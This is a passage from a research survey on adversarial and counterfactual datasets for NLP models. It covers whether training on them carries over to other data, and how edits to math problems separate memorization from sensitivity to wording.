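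*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) used a similar screen on a larger scale. It has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 experts, with a prize pool of $500,000. Before experts could submit a question, several leading models tried to answer it. Exact-answer questions passed only if the models failed, and multiple-choice questions passed if the models did worse on average than random guessing. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 passed and went to human reviewers.

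| Model | Accuracy in early 2025 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% |
| Grok 2 | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% |
| o1 | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (text-only questions) | 8.5% |
| o3-mini (text-only questions) | 13.4% |

About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice, with at least five options each. Random guessing on those alone could score up to 4.8% overall, and four of the eight models scored less than that. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are partly by design. They attribute the remaining correct answers to inconsistency, since a model that fails a question during screening may get it right on another attempt. They also warn that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

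They nevertheless present the low scores as a sign of a large gap between models and human experts. The selection makes the size of that gap hard to judge, because each question's writer knew the answer while the screening models, by design, did not. The models did much better on the more than 80% of attempts that failed the screen.

The questions were also hard for models that had played little or no part in screening them. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini came out in January 2025, around the time of the benchmark's release, so they are unlikely to have been used to screen many questions, yet they scored only 8.5% and 13.4%. Leaving a model out of the selection therefore probably raised its score by no more than a few points, at least for models of that generation.

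By September 2026, the best score on the exam's text-only questions was 61.4%, compared with 13.4% for o3-mini. That 48-point rise is much too large to come mainly from new models making different errors. Some of it could come from models having seen the questions, which have been public since the exam's release. Phan and colleagues kept a private set of questions to check for such exposure. In early 2025, they thought models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of that year.

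## Do gains on these tests carry over to other data?

Developers can raise a model's score on a contrast set or an adversarial test by training it on similar items. To find out whether the model has also improved at the task, researchers have to test it on data that wasn't written to expose a model's weaknesses, such as questions from a different source. Most of the evidence comes from experiments that train the same model on different datasets and compare the results.

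### Assigning question writers at random

Adversarial and ordinary datasets usually differ in their texts, writers and pay, and in whether the writers were trying to fool a model. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) ran an experiment that removed most of the other differences. They randomly assigned 741 crowd workers to write questions meant to fool BERT, questions meant to fool ELECTRA (another pretrained language model), or questions with no model present. All three groups used the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Workers earned $0.75 for writing five questions about a passage and highlighting the answers, and those facing a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong.

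The researchers then built three training sets for each adversary, matched passage by passage. Suppose two of the five questions about a passage fooled BERT. The sets then contain:

- **Fooling questions:** those two.
- **Random adversarial questions:** two drawn at random from the five written against BERT, whether or not they fooled it.
- **Standard questions:** two drawn at random from the five written about the same passage without a model.

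The three BERT sets have about 11,300 training questions each. Comparing random adversarial questions with standard ones shows the effect of asking writers to fool a model, while comparing them with the fooling questions shows the effect of keeping only those that succeeded.

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues trained several models on each set and tested them on the three adversarial datasets from *Beat the AI* and on 12 other question-answering datasets. The table gives RoBERTa's exact-match scores for some of these, with averages calculated from the paper's figures.

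| Test data | Trained on fooling questions | Trained on random adversarial questions | Trained on standard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written against RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| Written against BERT | 30.2 | 31.3 | 20.0 |
| Written against BiDAF | 46.3 | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| DROP | 34.1 | 38.1 | 24.4 |
| SQuAD | 60.0 | 65.4 | 66.4 |
| NewsQA | 33.8 | 39.5 | 44.0 |
| TriviaQA | 37.0 | 43.3 | 47.0 |
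| SearchQA | 15.3 | 17.0 | 24.9 |
| Average of the 12 other datasets | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

On the earlier adversarial datasets, RoBERTa scored 9.1, 10.2 and 6.3 points higher when trained on fooling questions than when trained on standard ones. (These figures are from the paper's table; its text gives 9.3 and 6.2 for the last two.) But training on standard questions gave better results on 11 of the 12 other datasets. The exception was DROP, which is itself adversarial.

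Most of the loss came from keeping only the questions that fooled the model. Training RoBERTa on random adversarial questions instead of standard ones lowered its score by 1.3 points on average, and restricting the set to fooling questions lowered it by another 4.6. That restriction didn't help on the adversarial datasets either, where training on the random questions gave slightly better results on average.

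BERT gained less from training on fooling questions and lost more. Compared with training on standard questions, it scored about two points higher on the dataset written against RoBERTa, about the same on the one written against BERT, and five points lower on the one written against BiDAF. On the 12 other datasets, it scored almost ten points lower on average. BERT's scores varied a lot between training runs on the fooling questions, so unstable training may explain some of this loss.

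Developers would rarely train on adversarial questions alone, so the study also covers training on each set combined with 23,100 existing questions from Natural Questions, a dataset of real search queries. The next table shows the effect on RoBERTa. The held-out questions are also from Natural Questions.

| Training data | Held-out questions | Average of 3 adversarial datasets | Average of 12 other datasets |
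|---|---|---|---|
| Existing questions only | 73.5 | 26.7 | 46.6 |
| With fooling questions | 72.6 | 36.9 | 42.2 |
| With random adversarial questions | 72.8 | 37.0 | 47.0 |
| With standard questions | 73.0 | 28.7 | 47.7 |

Adding fooling questions raised the adversarial average by 10 points but lowered the average on the other datasets by more than 4. The adversarial tests alone would not have shown this drop, and the held-out score hardly changed. With random adversarial questions, the model kept the adversarial gain and lost almost nothing on the other datasets, though it still did slightly worse on them than with standard questions.

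### Why would fooling questions do harm?

The writers asked about different subjects when they were trying to fool BERT. Each BERT set has 1,130 validation questions, and the number beginning with "when" was 148 in the standard set, 103 in the random adversarial set and 50 in the fooling set. Questions with "who" also became rarer. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues suggest that BERT was already good at questions about dates and people, so writers who wanted the bonus asked about other subjects. Training on the adversarial questions therefore gives a model fewer examples of questions that are common in ordinary data.

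The same shift may explain the gain on DROP's numerical questions. In samples of 100, 18 of the random adversarial questions and 11 of the fooling questions needed numerical reasoning, compared with 7 of the standard ones. This order fits RoBERTa's scores on DROP, but the samples are too small to establish it. The questions written against ELECTRA did not show the same increase in numerical reasoning, yet training on random questions from that group also raised RoBERTa's DROP score, by about 7 points.

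Wrong answers in the training data are another likely cause. Other workers checked only about a fifth of the collected questions, and the researchers discarded all of a writer's questions if at least 20% of the checked ones failed. Some bad questions must have survived, and they are more common among apparent model errors than among questions in general. A model trained on them learns to give wrong answers. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues did not measure how much of the loss this explains. Doing so would require training on fully checked fooling questions.

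They suggest having writers edit an existing question until the model fails, instead of writing one from scratch. This could keep the topics closer to those in ordinary data, but it would not remove wrong answers.

### Adversarial NLI with equal amounts of data

The results from Adversarial NLI look more favourable. Nie and colleagues used validation items to compare two RoBERTa models trained on equal numbers of examples. One was trained only on SNLI and MNLI, about 943,000 pairs in total. For the other, they replaced about 163,000 of those pairs with the ANLI training data.

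| Training data | ANLI round 1 | ANLI round 2 | ANLI round 3 | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MNLI | 48.0 | 24.8 | 31.1 | 93.2 | 90.8 |
| The same number of pairs, including ANLI | 73.3 | 42.4 | 40.5 | 93.3 | 90.8 |

The replacement raised scores on the three ANLI rounds by 9 to 25 points and left SNLI and MNLI unchanged. In a second comparison with less data, SNLI and MNLI scores changed by at most half a point in either direction. Nie and colleagues describe these results as an improvement on all the datasets, but outside ANLI the figures show only that the replacement did no harm. Most of the training data still came from SNLI and MNLI, so scores on them don't measure how the model does on an unfamiliar source.

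Gains from one round carried over only weakly to later ones. BERT is the best model for checking this, because writers did not target it in rounds 2 and 3. Adding the round 1 training data raised BERT's score from 28.9% to 32.6% on round 2 and from 28.8% to 29.3% on round 3. When the round 2 data was added too, BERT reached 45.2% on round 2 but only 33.4% on round 3. Adding the round 3 data raised its round 3 score to 46.1%. Round 3 includes new kinds of text, which may account for some of the weak carryover, but round 2 uses the same kind of Wikipedia passage as round 1.

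Training on ANLI data did help on some of the NLI stress tests, which other researchers had built using a program to generate several kinds of challenging items. Adding the ANLI data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6% and on antonyms by 4 to 5 points. It made almost no difference on the tests for negation, word overlap, sentence length and spelling errors, or on the Hard items of SNLI. This comparison did not hold the amount of data constant, but simply adding more data would be unlikely to improve numerical reasoning so much more than everything else.

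About a third of the verified errors in ANLI's first two rounds involved numbers or dates, so the writers had provided many examples of the skill that improved most. DROP, which also tests numerical reasoning, was the only other dataset on which training with questions written to fool a model helped RoBERTa. In both cases, adversarial data seems to have improved results on tests of a skill the writers had concentrated on, without making the model better in general.

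Nie and colleagues also found that verified model errors were much more useful for training than the same number of unverified examples. The randomized study found no such advantage for fooling questions, most of which nobody had verified. This difference gives some support to the idea that wrong answers contributed to the harm, although the two studies used different tasks and tests.

### Twenty rounds on ten passages

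The randomized study had a single round with fixed adversaries, so its writers never had to find new weaknesses after a model had learned from the old ones. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2021) tested whether adversarial collection helps over a longer period. To make this affordable, the study used only ten passages, covering science, biography, history and fiction, and reduced NLI to two labels (entailed or not).

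Three separate groups of crowd workers wrote second sentences for these passages over 20 rounds. One group had no model, one faced a RoBERTa model that stayed the same, and one faced a RoBERTa model that the researchers retrained after every round on everything its group had written. Each group wrote 550 sentences per round, and at least three other people checked every label. After these checks, 7,684 examples remained from the group with no model, 7,102 from the fixed-model group and 6,911 from the updated-model group.

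For the main test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 new sentences about the same ten passages without using a model. Crowd workers then labelled them, and the team removed 21 that too few people had labelled as intended. People averaged 93.2% on the rest.

During the first four rounds, models trained on the standard data did best. Their accuracy then levelled off, while the models trained on adversarial data continued to improve. By round 20, the model trained on data from the updated-adversary group scored 84.4% and made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on standard data, which implies that the latter scored about 79%. The model trained on fixed-adversary data scored between the two, and all the differences were statistically significant.

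The benefit also extended to ALBERT, a different type of pretrained model from the one the writers had attacked. ALBERT's accuracy was 83.1% with the standard data, 84.6% with the fixed-adversary data and 85.8% with the updated-adversary data. It made about 16% fewer errors with the updated-adversary data than with the standard data, a smaller reduction than RoBERTa's.

Differences between the sentences may explain this. Those written against the updated model were longer, used more varied vocabulary and became more complex from round to round. They also contained fewer artifacts, as a model that saw only the second sentences classified 69.7% of them correctly, compared with 75.4% of the standard ones. Wallace, Williams and colleagues suggest that varied and difficult examples are hard to learn from in small numbers but more useful in large ones. Each example cost about twice as much to collect,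 which they consider worthwhile because the standard data had stopped helping.

But this improvement did not carry over to other data. The researchers also tested the final models on HANS and on the part of MNLI drawn from sources absent from its training data. The models from all three groups scored about the same as the original RoBERTa model, which had seen none of the new data.

### Is it the rounds, the task or the test?

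If Wallace, Williams and colleagues had stopped after a few rounds, they would have concluded from the expert-written test that standard data was better, as in the randomized study. But each round also added examples. By the end, a model had been trained on about 700 sentences per passage, compared with about three questions per passage in the randomized study's BERT sets. The advantage may therefore come more from having many examples per passage than from repeatedly updating the adversary. The fixed-adversary data supports this explanation, since it also beat the standard data after 20 rounds without any updates.

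The choice of test explains more of the disagreement, so the three projects conflict less than their summaries suggest. Adversarial training data helped in all three when the test items were also adversarial or were about the same passages. On ordinary data from other sources, it hurt performance in the randomized study and made no clear difference in the 20-round study. ANLI's results on SNLI and MNLI also barely changed.

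That flat result after 20 rounds is not strong evidence against larger projects. The RoBERTa models had already trained on SNLI, MNLI and a fact-checking dataset, and about 7,000 more sentences on ten passages could hardly have changed their performance on other data. Wallace, Williams and colleagues chose ten passages to simulate on a small scale what many years of collection might do across many passages. We don't know whether the same advantage would appear with thousands of passages.

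The task could also matter, because two of the projects used NLI and the randomized study used question answering. None of them varied only the task, so its effect can't be separated from differences in checking, pay and the amount of earlier training.

### Training on counterfactual revisions

Counterfactual revisions, the label-changing edits that crowd workers made to film reviews and SNLI pairs, showed early promise as training data. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton trained five kinds of model on two sets of about 3,400 film reviews, one containing only originals and the other split equally between originals and their revisions. They tested the models on Amazon product reviews, tweets and Yelp reviews.

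| Model and training data | Amazon | Twitter | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, originals only | 80.0 | 79.3 | 85.3 |
| BERT, originals and revisions | 85.1 | 82.9 | 89.4 |
| LSTM, originals only | 65.9 | 55.3 | 78.0 |
| LSTM, originals and revisions | 82.7 | 68.7 | 86.2 |

Revisions improved 14 of the 15 results. These tests address the question more directly than most because their texts came from other sources and nobody had edited them. A simple word-counting model shows how the revisions helped. After training on originals alone, it associated "romantic" with praise and "horror" with criticism. Editors usually left such words unchanged when they reversed a review's sentiment, so in the combined data the words no longer predicted the label.

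For NLI, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton used 8,300 training pairs and tested only on SNLI and on revised SNLI pairs. Replacing ordinary training pairs with revisions raised BERT's accuracy from 44.6% to 64.6% on pairs with a revised first sentence, and from 66.1% to 69.6% on pairs with a revised second sentence. Its accuracy on the ordinary SNLI test fell from 77.8% to 73.5%. BERT trained on 500,000 ordinary pairs scored only 54.3% on pairs with a revised first sentence, so more ordinary data alone doesn't explain the 20-point gain. When an editor revises the first sentence, the same second sentence appears with different labels, so a model can't rely on the second sentence alone.

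*Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (Huang, Liu and Bowman, 2020) compares RoBERTa models trained on the same 8,300 original and revised pairs, on 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and on only the 1,700 originals from which the revisions came. For each training set, it reports the median result of many versions, trained with different settings, on MNLI, whose texts come from sources other than SNLI's captions. The 8,300 original and revised pairs gave better results than the 1,700 originals alone, but no better than the 8,300 ordinary pairs.

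Models trained with revisions did worse on one stress test than models trained on ordinary pairs, and worse even than models trained on the 1,700 originals alone. The test adds the phrase "and false is not true" to the second sentence, which introduces a negation but leaves the correct label unchanged.

Huang and colleagues point to the lack of variety in minimal edits. Each revision repeats most of an earlier example, so the revised dataset contained 42,500 distinct four-word sequences, compared with 60,200 in the ordinary one. They also consider cost, citing earlier work in which revising BoolQ questions was worthwhile only if a revision cost less than a new question, and other work in which workers took about as long to edit an example as to write one.

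### How a revision can hide a useful feature

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, give a more exact explanation. In their example, a text about a woman whose two children are eating a pizza entails the sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something". An editor turns the sentence into a contradiction by changing "eating" to "drinking", but could instead have changed "two" to "three". In the resulting pair, "two" appears once with each label. A model trained on many such pairs may learn to rely on verbs and ignore numbers.

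A simple linear model shows why. Let the label $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$, with both equally common, and suppose a feature $x_j$ has the average value $y\mu_j$ in the original examples. If editors reverse every label but leave this feature alone, its average product with the label in the combined data is

$$E[x_j y]=\tfrac12\mu_j+\tfrac12(-\mu_j)=0.$$

The feature no longer predicts the label. This is desirable if $x_j$ is the word "horror" in a film review, but it also happens if $x_j$ is a number that determines the answer. If the editors instead move a feature to the average value for the new label, the product stays at $\mu_j$ and the model can still learn from it. Revisions therefore work as intended only if the editors, taken together, change all the features that matter. Joshi and He prove for this kind of model that if the edits cover too few of these features, training with revisions can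 give a larger error than training without them.

They then sorted real revisions by type to test the idea on them. They trained each RoBERTa model in the next table on 1,400 examples, either ordinary SNLI pairs or 700 originals and 700 revisions of a single type. The columns give accuracy on revised test items of each type.

| Training data | Word replaced | Words inserted | Phrase replaced | Number changed | Negation changed | Words deleted |
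|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word replaced | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Words inserted | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replaced | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on replaced words raised accuracy on new items with replaced words by 4.5 points and lowered it on every other type of edit. Training on inserted words lowered accuracy on items with changed negations by 14 points. Training on replaced phrases had milder effects, perhaps because this broad type overlaps with others.

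In the same experiment on BoolQ, by contrast, training on questions with replaced words improved accuracy on all five types of edit tested, by 2 to 12 points. Revisions made up only 683 of about 9,400 training examples, so the model may still have learned from the originals the features that the editors had left alone. Even so, when Joshi and He increased the number of BoolQ revisions, scores fell on MultiRC, a reading dataset from other sources.

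Variety also mattered outside SNLI. With the training set fixed at 1,400 examples, accuracy on MNLI rose with the number of revision types. With all the types included, the benefit soon disappeared as the number of revisions grew, and revised data beat ordinary data on MNLI only below about 2,000 examples. Revisions made little difference to BERT (60.2% compared with 59.7%) but lowered RoBERTa's accuracy from 73.8% to 70.0%. RoBERTa has had more pretraining and can apparently learn more from the varied ordinary pairs.

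The revisions had also strengthened an old artifact. Pairs with "no" or "not" in the second sentence were contradictions even more often among the revisions than among the originals. This is probably because workers often added "no" when they turned an entailed sentence into a contradiction. The word is among the ten most common additions for that change in the lists of edits that Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton published. Training with revisions lowered accuracy from 63.3% to 55.7% on MNLI pairs that contain a negation but are not contradictions, which explains the poor result that Huang and colleagues had found on negation.

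The gains on sentiment are consistent with this account, because they came from small training sets and from models with less pretraining than RoBERTa, the conditions in which revisions helped most for NLI. An editor who reverses a review's sentiment also has to change opinions in several places, so a single revision covers more of the features that matter. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger, looser changes. Training with these revisions improved sentiment results on both the original kind of text and other kinds, and in some settings it worked better than training with human-written revisions. Changing as little as possible makes contrast sets useful as tests but seems to limit their value for training.

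### Does held-out accuracy already predict the rest?

Image models with higher i.i.d. test accuracy often do better on new kinds of data too. If this were always true of models, researchers could compare them with ordinary tests alone. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared many models' scores on their usual test data with their scores on related data from a different distribution, including new versions of standard image tests, satellite photographs and pictures of wildlife. The two scores were strongly correlated across model designs, settings, amounts of training data and training times.

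Such relationships are usually closer to a straight line if each accuracy is first converted with the inverse of the normal distribution function, $\Phi^{-1}$:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy on new data})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{i.i.d. accuracy})+b.$$

With $a=1$ and $b=-0.5$, for example, models with i.i.d. accuracies of 80%, 90% and 95% would score about 63%, 78% and 87% on the new data. Every model does worse, but the order stays the same. When the correlation is high, i.i.d. accuracy can therefore rank models, as it did for the rebuilt ImageNet test, but the size of the drop has to be measured on the new data. A training method makes a model more robust in this sense only if it lifts the model above the line rather than just moving it further along.

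The pattern has exceptions even for images. Miller and colleagues found weaker correlations for some artificial distortions and for a dataset of tissue samples.

*Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models* (Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues, 2022) tested more than 350 models on 16 datasets. In many cases, a model's i.i.d. accuracy alone determined its accuracy on other data, whatever its design. Training methods intended to increase robustness made no significant difference. Models that answered from an instruction or a few examples in the prompt were the clearest exceptions. They were more robust than models fully fine-tuned on a dataset, perhaps because they had less opportunity to learn its artifacts.

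In a different kind of exception, the three models in the randomized study scored almost the same on held-out questions from Natural Questions before training on any of the new questions.

| Model | Held-out questions | Average of 12 other datasets | Average of 3 adversarial datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 73.3 | 20.2 | 8.9 |
| ELECTRA | 74.2 | 28.7 | 15.4 |
| RoBERTa | 73.5 | 46.6 | 26.7 |

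RoBERTa scored more than twice as high as BERT on the 12 other datasets, although their held-out scores differed by only 0.2 points. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues mention an explanation from earlier research, that RoBERTa was pretrained on a larger and more diverse dataset. Held-out accuracy may predict performance on other datasets well across many models, but two models with similar held-out accuracy can still perform very differently on those datasets.

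### Do adversarial tests break the pattern?

These three models ranked in the same order on *Beat the AI*'s adversarial questions as on the 12 other datasets, while their scores on the held-out questions were nearly the same. Writers had chosen the questions in two of the three adversarial datasets to fool BERT and RoBERTa, which should have favoured ELECTRA, yet RoBERTa still came first on both. Three models are too few to establish a rule, but here the adversarial scores gave information about performance on other data that the held-out score did not.

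Adding adversarial questions to RoBERTa's training data raised its scores by 10 points on the adversarial datasets but lowered them by 4 on the others. An adversarial test can therefore be a fair guide to performance on other data for models that have not trained on adversarial questions, but a poor one for models that have. For this reason, natural and adversarial changes in the data also need separate analysis. *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models* (2020) does this for models trained on SQuAD.

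Choosing examples because they fool a particular model can also distort how an adversarial test ranks models, as it did when it reversed the order of BERT and RoBERTa on ANLI's later rounds. Such a reversal is weak evidence of how either model would do on ordinary text from a new source.

That problem does not affect the eight newer models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested. The correlation between the models' MNLI and ANLI scores is almost exactly zero. It rises to about 0.3 without Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering.

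With only eight models, chance could have a large effect on the correlation, and MNLI is not a true i.i.d. test for them. The researchers didn't train them on it, but its examples have been public for years, and some of the models but not others may have learned from them. That alone could weaken the correlation. A low correlation with ANLI also doesn't show which of the two scores better predicts performance on ordinary new text. Finding out would require testing the same models on a third set of NLI items, drawn from sources that neither dataset used and not selected for difficulty.

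## How are these tests used on general-purpose models, which have no matching training set?

Held-out accuracy has a clear meaning when researchers split one pool of examples and know which part the model trained on. Outsiders don't know this for a general-purpose model such as GPT-5 or Claude, because developers train these models on huge amounts of web text without publishing a full list of it. Most benchmarks have been on the web for years, so the training data may include test items and their answers. That would violate one of Freiesleben and Zezulka's conditions for a sound estimate, that the test items are independent of the model. No benchmark score can therefore safely count as i.i.d. test accuracy.

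It also makes a drop on edited items harder to interpret. For a model fine-tuned on a known training set, the pivot and its edited versions are all new. For a general-purpose model, the pivot may be familiar and only the edit new. A lower score after an edit then has at least three possible causes:

- The model had memorized the original, which raised its original score and may lead it to repeat the old answer.
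- The model is sensitive to wording, so almost any change would have hurt.
- The edit made the problem harder.

How much a model's score drops on edited items depends on whether it repeats memorized answers or solves the items afresh. Suppose it has memorized the answers to a share $m$ of the originals and solves the rest with accuracy $a$, so its original score is $m+(1-m)a$. Suppose also that each edit changes the answer but not the difficulty. If the model solves every edited item afresh, it scores $a$, a drop of $m(1-a)$. If it repeats the memorized answers, which are now wrong, it scores $(1-m)a$, a drop of $m$. With $m=20\%$ and $a=70\%$, the score falls from 76% to 70% in the first case and to 56% in the second.

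### How could an experiment tell the causes apart?

Researchers can edit the same item in several ways, because each cause predicts a different pattern of scores.

| Version of the item | If the model memorized the original | If it is sensitive to wording | If difficulty is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase, same answer | Little change | Score falls | Little change |
| New numbers, same method, new answer | Score falls, often with the old answer | Score falls about as much as for the paraphrase | Little change |
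| New condition, new method, new answer | Score falls, often with the old method | Score falls | Score falls, for people too |

The table assumes that the model still recognizes a paraphrase of the original. As a further control, researchers could write both an original problem and a harder version and publish neither. A model can't have memorized them, so any difference in its accuracy on the two must come from difficulty or wording.

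*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) uses the first two rows of this design. It takes grade-school problems that a model solved at least once in ten attempts without writing out any reasoning. A program then changes exactly one number, skipping years, fractions and ordinals such as "3rd", and a separate edit paraphrases the problem. A model that relies on memory may keep giving the old answer after the number changes. But a model that solved a problem once in ten attempts may fail the next ten even if nothing has changed, so the unedited problems also need a second run.

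*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out that changing a number can also make a problem easier or harder, because it alters the mathematical constraints. That benchmark changes only the text, using fixed rules such as ciphers and reversals. This keeps the mathematics the same but produces text that few users would write.

### Changing the answer to a mathematics problem

GSM-Symbolic (Mirzadeh et al., 2024) popularized this kind of test. It turned 100 grade-school problems from the GSM8K benchmark into templates so a program could vary the names and numbers. Models' scores varied noticeably between versions of the same problem. Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried adding a clause that seemed relevant but didn't change the answer. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) cites accuracy drops of up to 65% from a single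 such clause.

Golsefid expanded the same 100 problems into 4,473 tests and ran them on four small or older models. The stronger ones did well despite paraphrases, typos and changes of format. Gemini 2.5 Flash also handled irrelevant additions, but GPT-4o mini did not. All four models fell below 80% of their starting accuracy when the prompt contained conflicting instructions. They also all did poorly on problems with an impossible premise, calculating an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility.

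*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American high-school competitions. Twelve PhD students wrote two edited versions of each problem, one with a simple edit and one with a hard edit, changing as little text as possible and always changing the answer. The original solution method still works after the simple edit but fails after the hard one, which requires a more difficult method.

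In one original problem, ten people sit around a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three were sitting in consecutive seats. There are $\binom{10}{3}=120$ possible groups and 10 consecutive ones, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the answer is $10/120=1/12$. A simple edit might change the number of people to eleven, and the same method would give $11/165=1/15$.

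The hard edit has the three people present in a specific order. It asks for the probability that the first and second presenters sat next to each other and that the second and third did too. Order now matters, so there are $10\times9\times8=720$ outcomes. The second presenter must sit between the other two. There are ten choices for that person and two ways to arrange the neighbours, which gives

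$$\frac{10\times2}{720}=\frac{1}{36}.$$

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, answered 1/12. It correctly noted that all three had to sit in consecutive seats but overlooked that only two of their six possible speaking orders put the middle person second. This is the answer to the original problem, as memorization would predict, though a student who had never seen the original could make the same mistake. The model was right in half of 20 further attempts. Huang and colleagues attribute 30% of its mistakes to this confusion.

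The table gives the accuracy of seven of the 18 models they tested, none of which could use a calculator or write programs.

| Model | Original | Simple edit | Hard edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
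| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

The paper's abstract reports drops of 16.5 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini from the simple edits to the hard edits. The drops from the original problems to the hard edits are 15.8 and 14.3 points. A drop on the hard edits isn't enough to show memorization, because the editors deliberately made those problems harder.

The simple edits provide better evidence. Huang and colleagues drew problems from both the official training set and the test set of MATH. If models had mainly memorized the training problems, simple edits should lower accuracy more on those than on the test problems.

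| Model | Change on training-set problems | Change on test-set problems |
|---|---|---|
| MetaMath 13B | −25.0 | +2.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −9.8 | +1.7 |
| GPT-4o | −7.9 | −0.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −5.5 | −7.0 |
| o1-mini | −0.6 | +2.6 |

MetaMath's developers had trained it on reworked versions of the MATH training problems. It lost 25 points on edited training problems and none on edited test problems, and differences in wording or difficulty don't easily explain that gap. The differences for the larger models are less reliable, since a single problem changes the score by 0.6 points in the first column and 0.9 in the second. The test set is also public, so equal changes in both columns may mean that a model had memorized both sets or neither.

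For the hard edits, Huang and colleagues examined 20 errors from o1-mini and 20 from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all on problems where the model had solved an easier version. They attribute 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude's to memorization, usually because the model had carried over an assumption or method from the original. o1-mini got 60 hard problems wrong in all. If 40% of those errors came from memorization and the model would otherwise have solved the problems, memorization accounts for about 9 of the 16 points it lost. Because the 40% estimate is based on only 20 errors, the true figure could be from about 4 to 14 points.

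The models less often repeated the original's answer outright. For 15 of the 18, fewer than 10% of errors on the hard versions matched it. The exceptions were o1-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Huang and colleagues also put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, so the model had definitely seen them. This helped nearly all the models on simple edits. On hard edits, it corrected 24% to 40% of the large commercial models' errors, but it also misled them on many problems they had previously solved. Most models gained less than 5 points overall. Seeing a similar solved problem can therefore cause the kind of mistake that Huang and colleagues attribute to memory.

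Researchers can also make sure a model knows the original by using famous puzzles. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) has 25 classic puzzles and 149 variants that change the correct answer, and models often gave the original solution to the variant. Researchers could measure how much the famous version contributes to these errors by comparing the variants with equally difficult puzzles that don't resemble a well-known one.

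*ReverseMath* (2026) changes the answer by reversing the problem. It hides one of the numbers, supplies the original answer and asks for the hidden number. For example, "Three boxes hold 12 pencils each. How many pencils are there?" becomes "Some boxes hold 12 pencils each, and there are 36 pencils. How many boxes are there?" The new answer, three, was already in the original problem, so nobody has to work it out. One language model writes the reversed problem, and another checks that it has a single solution and doesn't reveal the answer.

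### Searching for the wording that does most harm

Edits that keep the answer test sensitivity to wording more directly. Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, present a program called MaSTer that looks for a damaging rewording of each problem a model has solved. It works in a loop:

1. One language model rewrites the problem.
2. The target model answers the new version.
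3. A verifying model checks whether the meaning is the same and whether the target's answer is wrong.
4. If the target was right or the meaning changed, the rewriter uses this feedback to try again.

The program runs five such loops in parallel, each with up to three rewrites, for a total of up to 15. The target fails the problem if any rewrite succeeds. AIME 2025, in the table, is a difficult American competition with 30 problems.

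| Target model | Benchmark | Original accuracy | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 76.4 | 27.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | GSM8K | 95.3 | 69.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | GSM8K | 95.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | AIME 2025 | 50 | 20 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | AIME 2025 | 87 | 67 |

These are worst-case figures. If a model gets 98% of reworded problems right, with independent errors, the chance of at least one error in 15 attempts is $1-0.98^{15}$, or 26%. Gemma failed on 25% of the problems it had originally solved, so its result is consistent with 98% accuracy on any single rewording. The real attempts aren't independent, though, because the rewriter uses the results of earlier ones. Hou and colleagues ran a control experiment and concluded that the rewording, not repeated sampling, caused the failures.

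The verifier's mistakes add up in the same way. If it occasionally approves a rewrite that changes the correct answer, 15 attempts per problem create many chances for a false failure. On AIME, GPT-5 wrote and verified the rewrites, but no leading commercial model was tested. The drop for Qwen3-235B-Thinking, the strongest model tested, was six problems.

Which versions caused failures also depended on the model being tested, as it does when people write examples against a live model. Only 18% of the versions that made Llama 3.2 1B fail also made a much stronger DeepSeek model fail, while 73% of those that made the DeepSeek model fail also made Llama fail.

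### Rewording without a search

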